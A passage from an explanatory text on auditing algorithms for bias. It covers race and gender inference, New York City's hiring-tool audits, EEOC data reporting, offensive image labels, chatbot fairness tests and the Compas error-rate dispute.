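| Black applicants in every postcode | 16 points | 6.7 points | 2.7 points |

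Weighting nearly hides the direct discrimination because Black and white people from the same postcode get the same weights, which removes the difference between them. Adding surnames would separate some of them, but wouldn't solve the problem entirely. An auditor who relies on addresses will be best at finding disparities linked to where people live.

These errors can also distort a search for subgroups. Race is easier to guess from an address in a segregated city than in a mixed one. If direct discrimination produced the same true gap in two such cities, the gap would look larger in the segregated one, and FairTest would be more likely to report it. Before comparing subgroups, an auditor should check the race estimates in each subgroup against applicants who have stated their race.

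### Useful for measurement, wrong for individuals

Many researchers object to guessing people's gender at all. Dong and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, agree but argue that the objection doesn't settle whether the resulting statistics are accurate. They call a prediction illegitimate if it restricts people's ability to determine their own gender. By that standard, every gender prediction, even a correct one, is illegitimate to some degree because it treats gender as something others can read from a name or face. Wrong predictions also insult the people they mislabel, and transgender and nonbinary people bear most of the harm.

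A résumé screener has no data on how applicants identify, but its output can depend on whether a name looks male or female. To measure that effect, researchers need the gender people perceive from a name, which they can estimate by, for example, asking recruiters. Dong and Wang conclude that such estimates can reveal discrimination against women but are unsuitable for studying discrimination against people who don't conform to gender norms.

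They would allow the practice only if it brings a benefit that auditors can't reasonably get another way, such as by linking records to self-reported gender data. Auditors should report only group totals and define gender narrowly for the setting. They should also keep the continuous estimates instead of sorting people into categories, because continuous estimates tend to give results closer to those from self-reported data. This assumes that the estimates are well calibrated, meaning that about 75% of the people given a 75% probability belong to the group. Calibration isn't always enough, though, since the probabilities in the second postcode example are perfectly calibrated but still miss most of the gap.

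The argument from perception is strongest for direct discrimination and weaker for disparate impact. A program that penalises career breaks can exclude a woman called Alex who took time off to have a child, whatever gender a recruiter would infer from her name. The auditor would need to know that she is a woman, and a measure of perceived gender could get that wrong. It is also difficult to keep individual guesses out of decisions. As Dong and Wang note, researchers developed BISG to study and reduce racial disparities in healthcare, but advertisers could use it to target individuals.

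### New York City's audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires employers that use automated hiring tools to obtain an independent audit every year and publish the results. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group, the same ratio of selection rates used in the four-fifths rule. If the tool produces scores instead of selections, the auditor compares how often each group scores above the median. The ratios cover sex, race and combinations of the two.

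The city's rules leave people of unknown race or sex out of the ratios. The published summary must include the number of people left out. The city's guidance also prohibits auditors from filling the gaps with inferred data, which avoids the errors of BISG but makes the result depend on who chooses to report their race and sex.

Suppose 400 of the 1,000 white applicants and 400 of the 1,000 Black applicants to the postcode screener don't state their race. Of the applicants who don't state it, the program invites 208 who are white and 96 who are Black. Among those who do, the invitation rates are 52% for white applicants and 44% for Black applicants, so the published impact ratio is 0.85. The ratio for all applicants is 0.69. The summary would show that data on race was missing for 800 people, but readers could not tell from this whether the published ratio was too high or too low.

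An impact ratio describes real outcomes, so it can pick up proxies that a name-swapping test would miss. But the law doesn't require the auditor to look for an explanation or a less discriminatory alternative. According to Gaebler and colleagues, it doesn't legally oblige an employer to do anything when an audit finds a disparity, and employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools. Researchers found only 19 published audits linked to the law in its first six months. That count doesn't show how many employers broke the law, because a company without an audit may have decided that the law didn't apply to it.

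Enforcement has also been weak. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the responsible city department had received only two complaints in two years, according to National Law Review's *The Federal Government Quietly Removed Its AI Hiring Guidance* (2026). The Comptroller's auditors checked 32 employers' websites and found at least 17 possible violations that the department had missed.

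### The proposal to end workforce reports

On 21 July 2026 the EEOC voted two to one to propose ending its annual workforce reports. Since 1966 the agency has required most companies with at least 100 employees, and federal contractors with at least 50, to report the sex and race of their workers in broad job categories. The reports now use ten categories and typically cover more than 50 million employees, according to Olson and Savage (2026) in *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*.

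Andrea Lucas, the EEOC's chair, said the reports cost employers hundreds of millions of dollars and could encourage them to discriminate in order to diversify their workforces. Former Democratic commissioners and legal counsel replied that there was little evidence of companies routinely using the data for quotas or race-based hiring. Kalpana Kotagal, who cast the vote against, said the EEOC uses the reports to see whether a complaint may be part of a wider pattern. She gave the example of a California supermarket chain that the agency accuses of failing to recruit or hire people who aren't Hispanic. The chain's reports showed that nearly all its employees were Hispanic.

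The reports can't replace the data needed to test hiring software. They count employees instead of applicants, so nobody can calculate selection rates from them, and they don't show which program screened anyone. They are useful for identifying companies or industries that deserve a closer look. In the 2023 data, for example, white men held 52.7% of executive and senior management jobs but made up about a third of the workforce. Such a gap doesn't show what caused it, and the Supreme Court objected to the comparison in *Wards Cove* for the same reason.

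Employers would also lose a benchmark. Bricker's *EEOC Votes To Rescind Data Reporting Requirements* (2026) quotes the former officials in EEO Leaders, who say that industry figures can give employers "early-warning signals of potential discrimination in their own workplaces". The EEOC could still demand similar information in particular investigations, as Employment Law Worldview (2026) points out, but it would have less data to go on when choosing which companies to investigate.

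The proposal would not affect the demographic records that employers keep under the Uniform Guidelines, according to DirectEmployers (2026). Those records matter more for testing software because they include applicants. The EEOC's separate proposal to end the Guidelines' record-keeping requirements could therefore hinder this testing more, even though the public never sees the records.

### Using sensitive data in Europe

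European data protection law makes it hard to collect some of the information needed for bias tests. It prohibits organisations from processing data that reveals racial or ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Inferring someone's ethnicity from a surname can fall under the same rules. The prohibition does not cover sex or age, so employers can test for those disparities under the ordinary data protection rules.

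The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, added an exception that lets developers of high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, process sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access, keep the data from other organisations and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the permitted storage period ends.

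The condition about synthetic data is easier to meet for some tests than for others. A developer can use invented résumés to check whether a screener reacts to names, so that test would rarely justify collecting applicants' ethnicity. Finding an unknown proxy, such as the penalised postcode, requires data that preserves the real links between ethnicity and the contents of a résumé. Synthetic records contain those links only if their creator already knew about them. Because of the deletion rule, a developer who later updates the screener may also need to collect the same sensitive data again to repeat the test.

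## Offensive labels and associations in generated text

Tramèr and colleagues designed FairTest's Discovery mode for cases where an auditor doesn't know in advance which outputs to test. An image tagger, for example, can attach hundreds of different labels to a photo, and any of them might be offensive, whereas an auditor of a résumé screener usually knows which decision to test.

### Searching all the labels at once

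Discovery starts with a logistic regression that predicts a person's race, or another protected attribute, from the labels:

Pr(S = 1 | b₁, …, b_d) = logistic(β₀ + Σ βᵢbᵢ)

For an image tagger, S could be 1 if the photo shows a Black person and 0 if it shows a white person. There are d possible labels, and bᵢ is 1 if the tagger gave the photo label i and 0 if it didn't. The logistic function turns the total into a probability. The coefficient βᵢ measures how much label i changes the prediction when the other labels stay the same. If βᵢ is 0, the label doesn't change the prediction. If it is 2, the label multiplies the odds that the person is Black by e², or about 7.4.

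FairTest keeps the labels most strongly linked to each group, up to a number the developer chooses. It then tests each label separately on fresh data, for example by comparing how often each group receives it. If the data include contextual attributes such as age, FairTest repeats the regression each time it splits the population, so it can also find labels that are a problem in only one subgroup.

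The first step, the regression, can miss a label that matters. Suppose a tagger nearly always gives "lipstick" and "face powder" to the same photos. The regression can't isolate which label is linked to race, and it may split the association between them so that both rank low. Testing each label separately would avoid this, but FairTest does that only for the labels the regression selected.

### The image tagger experiment

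Tramèr and colleagues tried Discovery on a ready-made tagger with 200 possible labels. They used 1,405 photos of Black people and 1,243 photos of white people from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. The tagger gave each photo five labels. They then used FairTest to find the 35 labels most strongly associated with each race and test them on half of the photos. The table shows some of the results.

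| Label | Black people | White people | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart | 4% | 0% | 1.4 to 6.5 points |
| Drum | 4% | 0% | 1.0 to 6.0 points |
| Helmet | 8% | 3% | 1.0 to 8.9 points |
| Cattle | 2% | 0% | 0.4 to 4.3 points |
| Face powder | 1% | 10% | −13.4 to −5.3 points |
| Person | 96% | 99% | −5.6 to −0.4 points |
| Lipstick | 1% | 4% | −6.2 to −0.3 points |

"Cattle" stands out because calling people cattle is an insult. The researchers checked the photos with that label and found no farm animals. The result for "person" is also worrying because the tagger more often failed to recognise Black people as people.

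The strongest association in the table, "face powder", is probably harmless. Its p-value is about 6 × 10⁻¹², compared with 0.005 for "cattle", but few people would object to the label, and it may be correct. If ImageNet's photos of white people include more fashion portraits, an accurate tagger would apply the label to them more often. Likewise, "drum" is the right label for a photo of a drummer. Discovery compares the labels with race but not with the contents of the photos, so a developer has to look at the photos to find out which labels are wrong.

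### Why a rare insult escapes the test

Jacky Alciné could see from his own photos that Google's label was offensive, but a statistical test can detect an association only if the label recurs. In the ImageNet experiment, 53% of the photos showed Black people, so the chance that a label unrelated to race would be applied only to Black people in n photos is about 0.53ⁿ. This is 0.08 for four photos and 0.04 for five. A label applied only to Black people must therefore appear at least five times to be significant at the 0.05 level in a one-sided test.

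That calculation assumes the developer had this label in mind from the start. If the developer tests all 200 labels, a Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.00025, and the label has to appear 14 times. If the developer first selects 35 labels for each race, as Discovery did, the correction covers only 70 tests. The label then has to appear 12 times, but all 12 photos must be in the half reserved for testing.

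If a tagger makes such a mistake once in every 10,000 photos of Black people, a developer would need about 140,000 of these photos to expect 14 cases. Even if the label never appeared in 1,405 photos, the true rate could be as high as about 0.2%, which would produce many offensive labels in an app with millions of users.

Offence also depends on meaning, and more data would not solve that problem. Suppose a tagger mislabels one in 1,000 photos of people as "gorilla", whatever the person's race. The error is not associated with race, so by the definition it is not an unwarranted association. But the label repeats an old racist insult when it is applied to a Black person, while a white person might just find it silly.

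*Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes what a system does through generated text, such as demeaning or stereotyping someone, from the effects on people. Counting how often a system applies a word to each group can't establish either.

Developers can catch known insults by listing labels that should never be applied to a person and treating even one occurrence as a bug. *Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors* (2022) sorts labels in advance and counts a prediction as harmful if it falls into a "non-human" or "crime" category. The right category for a label can depend on the photos. The researchers treated "dog" as non-human in one dataset but only as "possibly non-human" in another, where some animal labels could be correct. Discovery is still useful because the people who write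 the list might overlook labels like "cattle".

### What Google did about the label

Google responded to the 2015 incident by removing "gorilla" from searches and image tags in Google Photos. A spokesperson confirmed this when Wired tested the service in 2018, according to the article's text in the AI Incident Database. Google had also blocked "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey". In Wired's tests, a search for "African american" returned only a picture of a grazing antelope, and "black woman" returned black-and-white photos of women.

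Five years later, the block still seemed to be in place. For *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023), The New York Times searched a collection of 44 images, some of which showed primates. PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023) reports that Google Photos found the cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys. Apple's app also failed to find the primates. Microsoft OneDrive failed to identify any animals, and Amazon Photos used labels that were too broad, according to the AI Incident Database's *Apparent Failure to Accurately Label Primates in Image Recognition Software*.

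These results may not describe Google Photos today. Google has since introduced searches in everyday language and a version that uses its Gemini model. In March 2026, after users complained about the new search, Google promised a simple switch back to the classic one (Ars Technica, *After complaints, Google will make it easier to disable gen AI search*, 2026).

Blocking a label guarantees that nobody will see it again, which matters when a single case does so much harm. It would also remove the association from a FairTest report. But it doesn't improve the model's ability to recognise Black people, and the tagger may output its second-ranked label instead. A developer who blocks a label should therefore run Discovery again on the remaining labels and check the rate for "person" in particular.

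### Harmful labels in newer image models

OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, scores how well a picture matches a piece of text, so it can choose among any labels a developer writes. OpenAI tested it on FairFace, a set of face photos labelled by race, sex and age. The possible labels were 14 combinations of race and sex, four non-human labels such as "gorilla" and "animal", and three crime-related labels such as "thief".

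CLIP put 4.9% of the faces it was tested on in a non-human category, according to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). The rate was about 14% for Black people and below 8% for every other group. CLIP also gave crime labels to 16.5% of the men and 9.8% of the women.

People aged 20 or under were the most likely to get both kinds of label. Adding "child" to the options made these errors far less common among young people. *Evaluating CLIP* (2021), a companion study, reports the results by age with and without the extra label. The model was the same in both tests, so a poor list of options can cause harmful labels, as can a poor model. A developer has to test the list that the finished product will use.

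Later models improved more on non-human labels than on crime labels. In *DataComp* (2023), a study of how to choose training data for models like CLIP, the two best models put at most 0.1% of any group's faces in non-human categories but still gave crime labels to a substantial share of people. *DataComp* tested the two kinds of label separately, but this can't explain the low non-human rate, because removing the crime labels could only have led the models to assign more faces to the remaining labels.

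Making a model larger or more accurate doesn't reliably reduce harmful labeling. *The Bias of Harmful Label Associations in Vision-Language Models* (2024) found that CLIP and BLIP-2 were four to seven times as likely to attach harmful labels to people with darker skin as to people with lighter skin. Larger models were more confident in the harmful labels, and better results on standard vision tasks didn't necessarily come with smaller disparities.

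Results in English may also not hold in other languages. Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?*, tested three multilingual versions of CLIP in ten languages. They measured how much the link between a face and a crime label differed between racial groups, relative to the lower group. On FairFace, the average for one model, NLLB-CLIP, was 0.13 in Spanish, 2.58 in English and 17.27 in Finnish. A relative measure can become very large when the lower figure is close to zero, so the Finnish result doesn't show that the model mislabelled many people. The researchers also used mostly machine-translated labels, and awkward translations could have affected the results. Even so, a company that sells a tagger in Finland would be unwise to test it only in English.

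### Looking for the source in the training data

Models like CLIP learn from pairs of pictures and captions on the web. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, audited a public collection of about 400 million such pairs. They used software to find the people in the pictures and label their apparent sex and race. On a sample, the software's race labels matched those of human judges nearly as often as the judges' labels matched each other, though neither rate was very high.

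The researchers then selected pictures whose captions contained any of 63 words related to crime. Men's share of these pictures was 57% higher than their share of the whole collection. The share was 51% higher for Black people, 206% higher for people who looked Middle Eastern, and 22% lower for both white and East Asian people.

They also searched for themes that nobody had specified in advance, which is close in spirit to Discovery. A model described each of roughly 200 million people in a sentence or more, and another program grouped the descriptions into recurring topics. To find the topics most typical of each group, the researchers calculated:

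PMI(i, t) = log [Pr(i, t) / (Pr(i) Pr(t))]

Here i is a group, such as South Asian men, and t is a topic. The expression is pointwise mutual information, the quantity that mutual information averages over all combinations of group and topic. It is positive if the topic and the group occur together more often than they would by chance.

As with the image tagger, only some of the strongest associations seem harmless, such as those linking South Asian men to cricket and kabaddi, a contact sport popular in India. Others linked Middle Eastern men to firearms and the military, and Black women to poverty and hunger. PMI tends to be high for rare topics that occur almost entirely with one group, so a high score doesn't mean that a topic is common.

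The patterns in the data seem to carry over to the models, at least for gender. For each of more than 2,000 social categories, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", the researchers compared the share of women in the training pictures with each model's tendency to associate the category with women. A linear fit accounted for roughly 60–70% of the variation in the bias of CLIP and of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the pictures showed people who weren't white. The researchers also didn't retrain a model on more balanced data, which would test more directly whether the data caused the bias.

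### When models decline to label people

Tests that ask a model to choose a label have become harder to run, because many newer models won't answer. In *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026) asked models questions from four earlier tests, such as which person in a picture is more intelligent. GPT-5 declined to answer 49% to 97% of them, depending on the test, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined 81% to 100%. Refusing such questions is sensible, but it leaves auditors with few answers to compare.

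The researchers therefore stopped asking about the person in the picture. They attached a FairFace photo with a note saying it showed the user, then asked for something unrelated, such as a story about an imaginary person. None of the models refused. Another model extracted each character's occupation, personality and other attributes, and the researchers scored how much these varied between groups of users, from 0 (no variation) to 100.

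All 20 models scored above zero. For stories, the average over gender and race was 29 for the 16 open models and 19 for the four proprietary ones. GPT-5 scored 14.5 for gender and 16.8 for race. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrote about mechanics more often for men and nurses more often for women. Differences were much smaller when the models answered exam questions, where GPT-5 scored 0.5 or less. A model's score on one task poorly predicted its score on another, so a test of stories can't replace a test of, say, career advice.

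Chance alone will produce a score above zero. If a job comes up in only ten stories, they will split six to four or more unevenly between men and women about three-quarters of the time, even if the photo has no effect. Auditors can estimate the score due to chance by dividing the users of one group at random and comparing the two halves. Without that estimate, a score of 14.5 is more useful for comparing models than for judging how biased a model is.

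Hirota and colleagues allowed models to match a character's gender to the user's, as possible personalisation. This raises the same problem as an explanatory factor. Suppose a model gives 80% of users a character of their own sex, and makes 20% of female characters nurses but only 2% of male ones. Nurses will then appear in 16.4% of the stories for women and 5.6% of those for men. If an auditor adds the character's sex to E, the gap disappears, although the model is still far more likely to make female characters nurses. Hirota and colleagues left the character's sex out, so their method would detect the gap.

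### Turning free text into features

A chatbot's answers have no fixed set of labels to put into a regression, so in 2024 OpenAI researchers had a language model write the labels. In the study, published as *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2025), they replayed real users' requests to ChatGPT models under different names. ChatGPT can remember a user's name from earlier conversations, and at the time it had access to a name in about 15% of chats.

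The procedure has four steps. First, the language model reads batches of requests, each with one response for a name from group A and one for a name from group B, and suggests recurring differences in at most six words each. Second, the model merges suggestions with nearly the same meaning. Third, it records which response in every pair shows each feature. Finally, the researchers keep the features whose frequency differs significantly between the groups. The first two steps create a set of labels, and the last two test them in much the same way as Discovery does.

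In 100,000 pairs of responses from GPT-4o mini, the responses to women's names used "more general and layman-friendly language" 53% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Responses to men's names were slightly more likely to use technical terms. Chance is not a plausible explanation, because with so many pairs, 53% is about 19 standard deviations from 50%. The measurement is less certain, because the model's ratings of features such as simple language agreed only weakly with people's ratings.

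OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* explains that the company wants ChatGPT to adapt to users' preferences, so a difference between responses is not automatically a fault. The researchers therefore had the model judge separately whether each pair of responses reflected a harmful stereotype. One request asked for five simple projects for "ece", which can stand for early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT chose education about half the time for a user called Ashley, but only 5% of the time for one called Anthony.

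Because a chatbot's answers vary from one attempt to the next, some pairs will match a stereotype by chance. The researchers subtracted the pairs that reverse it:

Net rate = Pr(pair fits the stereotype) − Pr(pair reverses it)

If Ashley gets education half the time, the chance that she gets education and Anthony gets engineering is 0.5 × 0.95, or 47.5%. The chance of the reverse is 0.5 × 0.05, or 2.5%, so the net rate is 45%. If both users got education half the time, each of these outcomes would occur 25% of the time and the net rate would be zero.

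Across all the requests studied, the net rate for gender was a fraction of 1% in every subject area. It was highest for open-ended tasks such as writing a story, and the oldest model, GPT-3.5, had the highest rates. The quality of the answers did not differ significantly. Even at a rate of 0.1%, a million pairs would include about 1,000 more that fit a stereotype than reverse it, and any single user would be unlikely to notice.

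When the researchers gave the judge information about which response had gone to which group, it labelled almost any difference a harmful stereotype, and often did the same after they swapped the groups. Its judgements improved when they hid the groups. The correlation with the average judgement of human raters was then 0.86 for gender, 0.75 for comparisons of Asian and white names, 0.67 for Black and white names, and 0.34 for Hispanic and white names. The findings on gender are therefore much better supported than those on race.

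Replaying the same request under another name only tests whether a chatbot reacts to the name. Men and women may write differently or ask about different things, and a chatbot could serve one group worse for those reasons. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect this, a weakness it shares with all tests that use fake profiles.

### Identity in the question

A test of users' names will also miss what a system writes about other people. Tangermann and Christian's *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups of People* (2026) reported in August on the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results. A week later, users were accusing Google's Gemini of bias based on the nationalities they named, according to Euronews' *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian* (2026).

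In *Reflections on Google’s AI Overview for “am alone with a muslim” query* (2026), Bhaskar Mitra, who studies information retrieval, reports that he reproduced a hostile answer to this search. Replacing "muslim" with "christian" or "hindu" didn't seem to produce one, but other people reported harmful answers about other religions and identities. Mitra thinks the results almost certainly vary with the user, place and time, and that Google may also be choosing at random among possible answers.

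One search for each religion is therefore weak evidence of unequal treatment. An auditor could run each search ten times under the same conditions. If five of the answers about Muslims were hostile and none of the answers about Christians were, the two-sided p-value would be about 0.03. Google wouldn't need to wait for that result before fixing the answer Mitra saw, because that answer would be just as offensive if the answers about Christians were equally hostile.

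## Uneven error rates

Finding uneven errors requires the true outcomes as well as the predictions. If a program predicted one hospital visit a year for every patient, its predictions would have no association with age, but its errors would be larger for older people if they needed more care. FairTest's Error Profiling therefore tests the size of each person's error instead of the prediction. The developer supplies the predictions and the true outcomes, and FairTest searches for groups with larger errors the same way it searches for unequal prices.

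### Errors in a health prediction

Tramèr and colleagues tried Error Profiling on a program that uses past insurance claims to predict how often a patient will visit hospital in the following year. They adapted a winning method from the Heritage Health Prize, a public competition, and used records for 86,359 people. On average, the predictions differed from the true number of visits by 0.42.

The error grew with age, most strongly among patients who had previously had urgent care. In that group, the average error was 1.07 for patients aged 61 to 99, compared with 0.33 for younger patients. Such errors could cost patients money, because one motive for the competition was to help insurers adjust premiums.

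An insurer would overcharge patients if the program predicted too many visits and undercharge them if it predicted too few. The average size of the errors doesn't distinguish between the two, so a developer should also test the signed error to see whether the program consistently overestimates one group's visits.

The scale used to measure errors also matters. This program predicts the logarithm of one plus the number of visits. On that scale, predicting one visit instead of three counts as the same size of error as predicting four instead of nine, although the first is off by two visits and the second by five. An insurer that charges by the visit should measure errors in visits.

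### Does low confidence explain the errors?

Tramèr and colleagues suspected that older patients' visits were harder to predict because they varied more. To check, they trained many versions of the program on random parts of the data and used the results to calculate a likely range for each prediction. They treated a narrow range as high confidence, then ran Error Profiling again with confidence as the explanatory factor, E.

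The correlation between age and error weakened overall. It was close to zero among patients with confident predictions but remained positive and significant among the others. The researchers suggested that an insurer could adjust premiums only for patients with confident predictions, about half of the total, or reduce any price increase when confidence was low.

Confidence accounts for much of the link, but it is a doubtful justification because it depends partly on the program. Different versions of a program may disagree about a patient because such patients' visits are irregular, or because the training data contains too few patients like them. An insurer that accepted confidence as an explanatory factor might never check for the second problem, which more data could fix. To tell the two apart, a developer could retrain the program several times, adding more older patients to the training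 data each time. If the program's errors on older patients keep falling, a lack of data is at least part of the cause.

Withholding uncertain predictions can also create a new disparity. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 younger and 1,000 older customers, and the program makes confident predictions for 700 younger customers and 300 older ones. In both groups, half of the people with confident predictions get a discount. That is 35% of all younger customers but only 15% of older ones. If the insurer used the predictions to raise premiums instead, the same policy would favour older customers. Tramèr and colleagues recommend testing any such remedy for disparate impact.

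### Two kinds of mistake

A yes-or-no prediction can be wrong in two ways, and the difference between them was central to a dispute over Compas, a program that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained two years of the county's scores and checked whether police had arrested the defendants again within two years. It counted scores of 5 or more as higher risk and published its counts in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*.

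| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, higher score | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, higher score | 1,369 | 505 |

Several measures follow from these counts:

| Measure | Meaning | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | Share of people with no new arrest who got a higher score | 45% | 23% |
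| False negative rate | Share of people with a new arrest who got a low score | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of people with a higher score who had a new arrest | 63% | 59% |
| Overall error rate | Share of all predictions that were wrong | 36% | 33% |

The true positive rate is the share of people with a new arrest who got a higher score, or 100% minus the false negative rate. Calibration is similar to predictive value but applies to each score separately. For example, if a score is calibrated between groups, Black and white defendants who score 7 have the same chance of a new arrest.

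A developer who tested only accuracy would find a gap of 3 percentage points. The gaps in false positives and false negatives are about 20 points each, but they nearly cancel out because they go in opposite directions. Error Profiling should therefore treat the two kinds of mistake as separate outputs.

### The Compas dispute

ProPublica concluded that Compas was biased against Black defendants because, among people who were not arrested again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher score. Northpointe, the company that made Compas, replied that a higher score meant much the same thing for both groups, since the predictive values were similar. Other researchers found that Compas was also well calibrated.

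Both sides' figures are compatible. A defendant who would not reoffend has good reason to care about the false positive rate, the chance that Compas will wrongly mark such a person as dangerous. A judge doesn't know who will reoffend and needs to know how much risk a given score indicates. If a score of 7 meant a higher risk for one race than another, the judge would have reason to interpret it differently by race.

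Chouldechova (2017) showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that large gaps in error rates remained at a higher cut-off than ProPublica's, which some critics thought was too low. The gaps also persisted among defendants with few earlier offences. Among people with no new arrest, the odds of a higher score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. Adjusting for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge reduced this ratio to about 1.7.

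A flaw in ProPublica's data weakens its figures on predictive value but not its main finding. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) showed that a processing error had raised the share of defendants with a new arrest from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the error barely changes the false positive rate, which is calculated only from people without a new arrest. Predictive value, however, depends on the share of defendants with a new arrest. If the error rates stay the same, the correction lowers overall predictive value from 61% to about 52%.

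### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova explained the dispute with an equation that holds for any yes-or-no prediction:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

A group's base rate (p) is the share of its members for whom the predicted event happens. If two groups have different base rates but the same positive predictive value (PPV) and true positive rate (TPR), their false positive rates (FPR) have to differ.

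Suppose that half of group A and a fifth of group B will reoffend, and that a program has a positive predictive value (PPV) and a true positive rate (TPR) of 0.8 in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

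In both groups, the program flags 80% of the people who will reoffend, and 80% of the people it flags do reoffend. Yet people in group A who will not reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged as those in the other group.

Closing this gap creates others. Lowering group A's false positive rate to 5% would mean wrongly flagging only 25 people. If the program's PPV stayed at 0.8, it could then correctly flag only 100, so it would miss 400 of the 500 who will reoffend. Alternatively, the program could raise group B's false positive rate to 20%, the same as group A's, by flagging 120 more people who will not reoffend. Only half of the flags in group B would then be correct, and the change would harm people in group B without helping anyone in group A.

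Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores expressed as probabilities. They considered three conditions. The scores are calibrated in each group, people who will reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and so do people who will not. Call these two averages x and y. With calibration, a group's average score equals its base rate, p, so:

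p = px + (1 − p)y

This rearranges to p / (1 − p) = y / (1 − x). If x and y are the same in both groups, the right-hand side is the same too, so the base rates must be equal. The only exception is perfect prediction, where x is 1 and y is 0.

Even approximately meeting the three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. This limit also applies to people who estimate risks without a computer, so replacing Compas with a judge's estimates would not remove it.

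### When is an error gap unwarranted?

An error gap is unwarranted only if no acceptable factor explains it, and a difference in base rates explains part of the Compas gap. In ProPublica's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants had a new arrest. If Compas had matched its positive predictive value and true positive rate for white defendants when scoring Black defendants, the higher base rate alone would have given Black defendants a false positive rate of 38%, compared with 23% for white defendants. The actual rate was 45%, because Compas also gave higher scores to a larger share of the Black defendants who had a new arrest than of the white defendants who did.

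Some gap is mathematically unavoidable, but more accurate predictions would make it smaller. In the example with groups A and B, raising PPV and TPR from 0.8 to 0.95 would reduce the false positive rates to 5% and 1.25%, and the gap between them from 15 percentage points to less than 4. Compas was wrong about a third of the time, so it had plenty of room for improvement.

Whether FairTest reports a gap depends on how the developer assigns the variables. Suppose race is the protected attribute, a higher Compas score is the output and a new arrest is the explanatory factor. The test then compares defendants with the same outcome, and Black defendants received higher scores about 20 percentage points more often than white defendants, both among those who were arrested again and among those who were not. If the developer swaps the output and the explanatory factor, the racial gap in new arrests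 among defendants with higher scores is only about 4 percentage points.

Which error rate to focus on should depend on how people will use the prediction. If a high score keeps defendants in jail, false positives deserve particular attention because they take away people's freedom. If a high score gives defendants access to help, false negatives matter more because those people miss out.

Using a different cut-off for each group could equalise some error rates. Chouldechova considers this an option, but it means treating people with the same score differently because of their race. American employers are not allowed to do this with employment tests.

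### When the recorded answer is wrong

All these calculations treat a new arrest as proof of reoffending. But police never identify many offenders. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. If police catch offenders from one group more often, an audit can find a gap in error rates that doesn't exist.

Suppose 400 of 1,000 people reoffend in each of two groups, C and D. A program flags 80% of the reoffenders and 10% of everyone else in each group. Police arrest three-quarters of the reoffenders in group C but only half of those in group D, regardless of whether the program flagged them.

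| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 380 | 380 |
| Arrested | 300 | 200 |
| Flagged and arrested | 240 | 160 |
| Flagged but not arrested | 140 | 220 |
| True false positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Apparent false positive rate | 20% | 27.5% |

The program appears biased against group D because more of that group's reoffenders escaped arrest and were counted as false positives. If police catch a larger share of Black offenders than white ones, this effect would make the gap that ProPublica measured smaller than the true gap. Wrongful arrests can hide false positives, because an innocent person with a high score who is arrested counts as a correct prediction.

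*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) challenges the common view that making a risk score fairer makes it less accurate. If the arrest records are biased, a fairer model may match them less well but still predict actual crime better. The study also found that models like Compas increased the bias already in the data.

Their argument weakens the appeal to base rates, because a difference in arrests may not reflect an equal difference in crime. But they also point out that reliable data on who commits crimes doesn't exist. Without it, nobody can measure how much of the false positive gap comes from real differences in reoffending and how much from policing.

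### Predicting costs instead of illness

Sometimes the records are accurate but measure the wrong thing. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. They compared its scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for extra care if their scores were in the top 3%.

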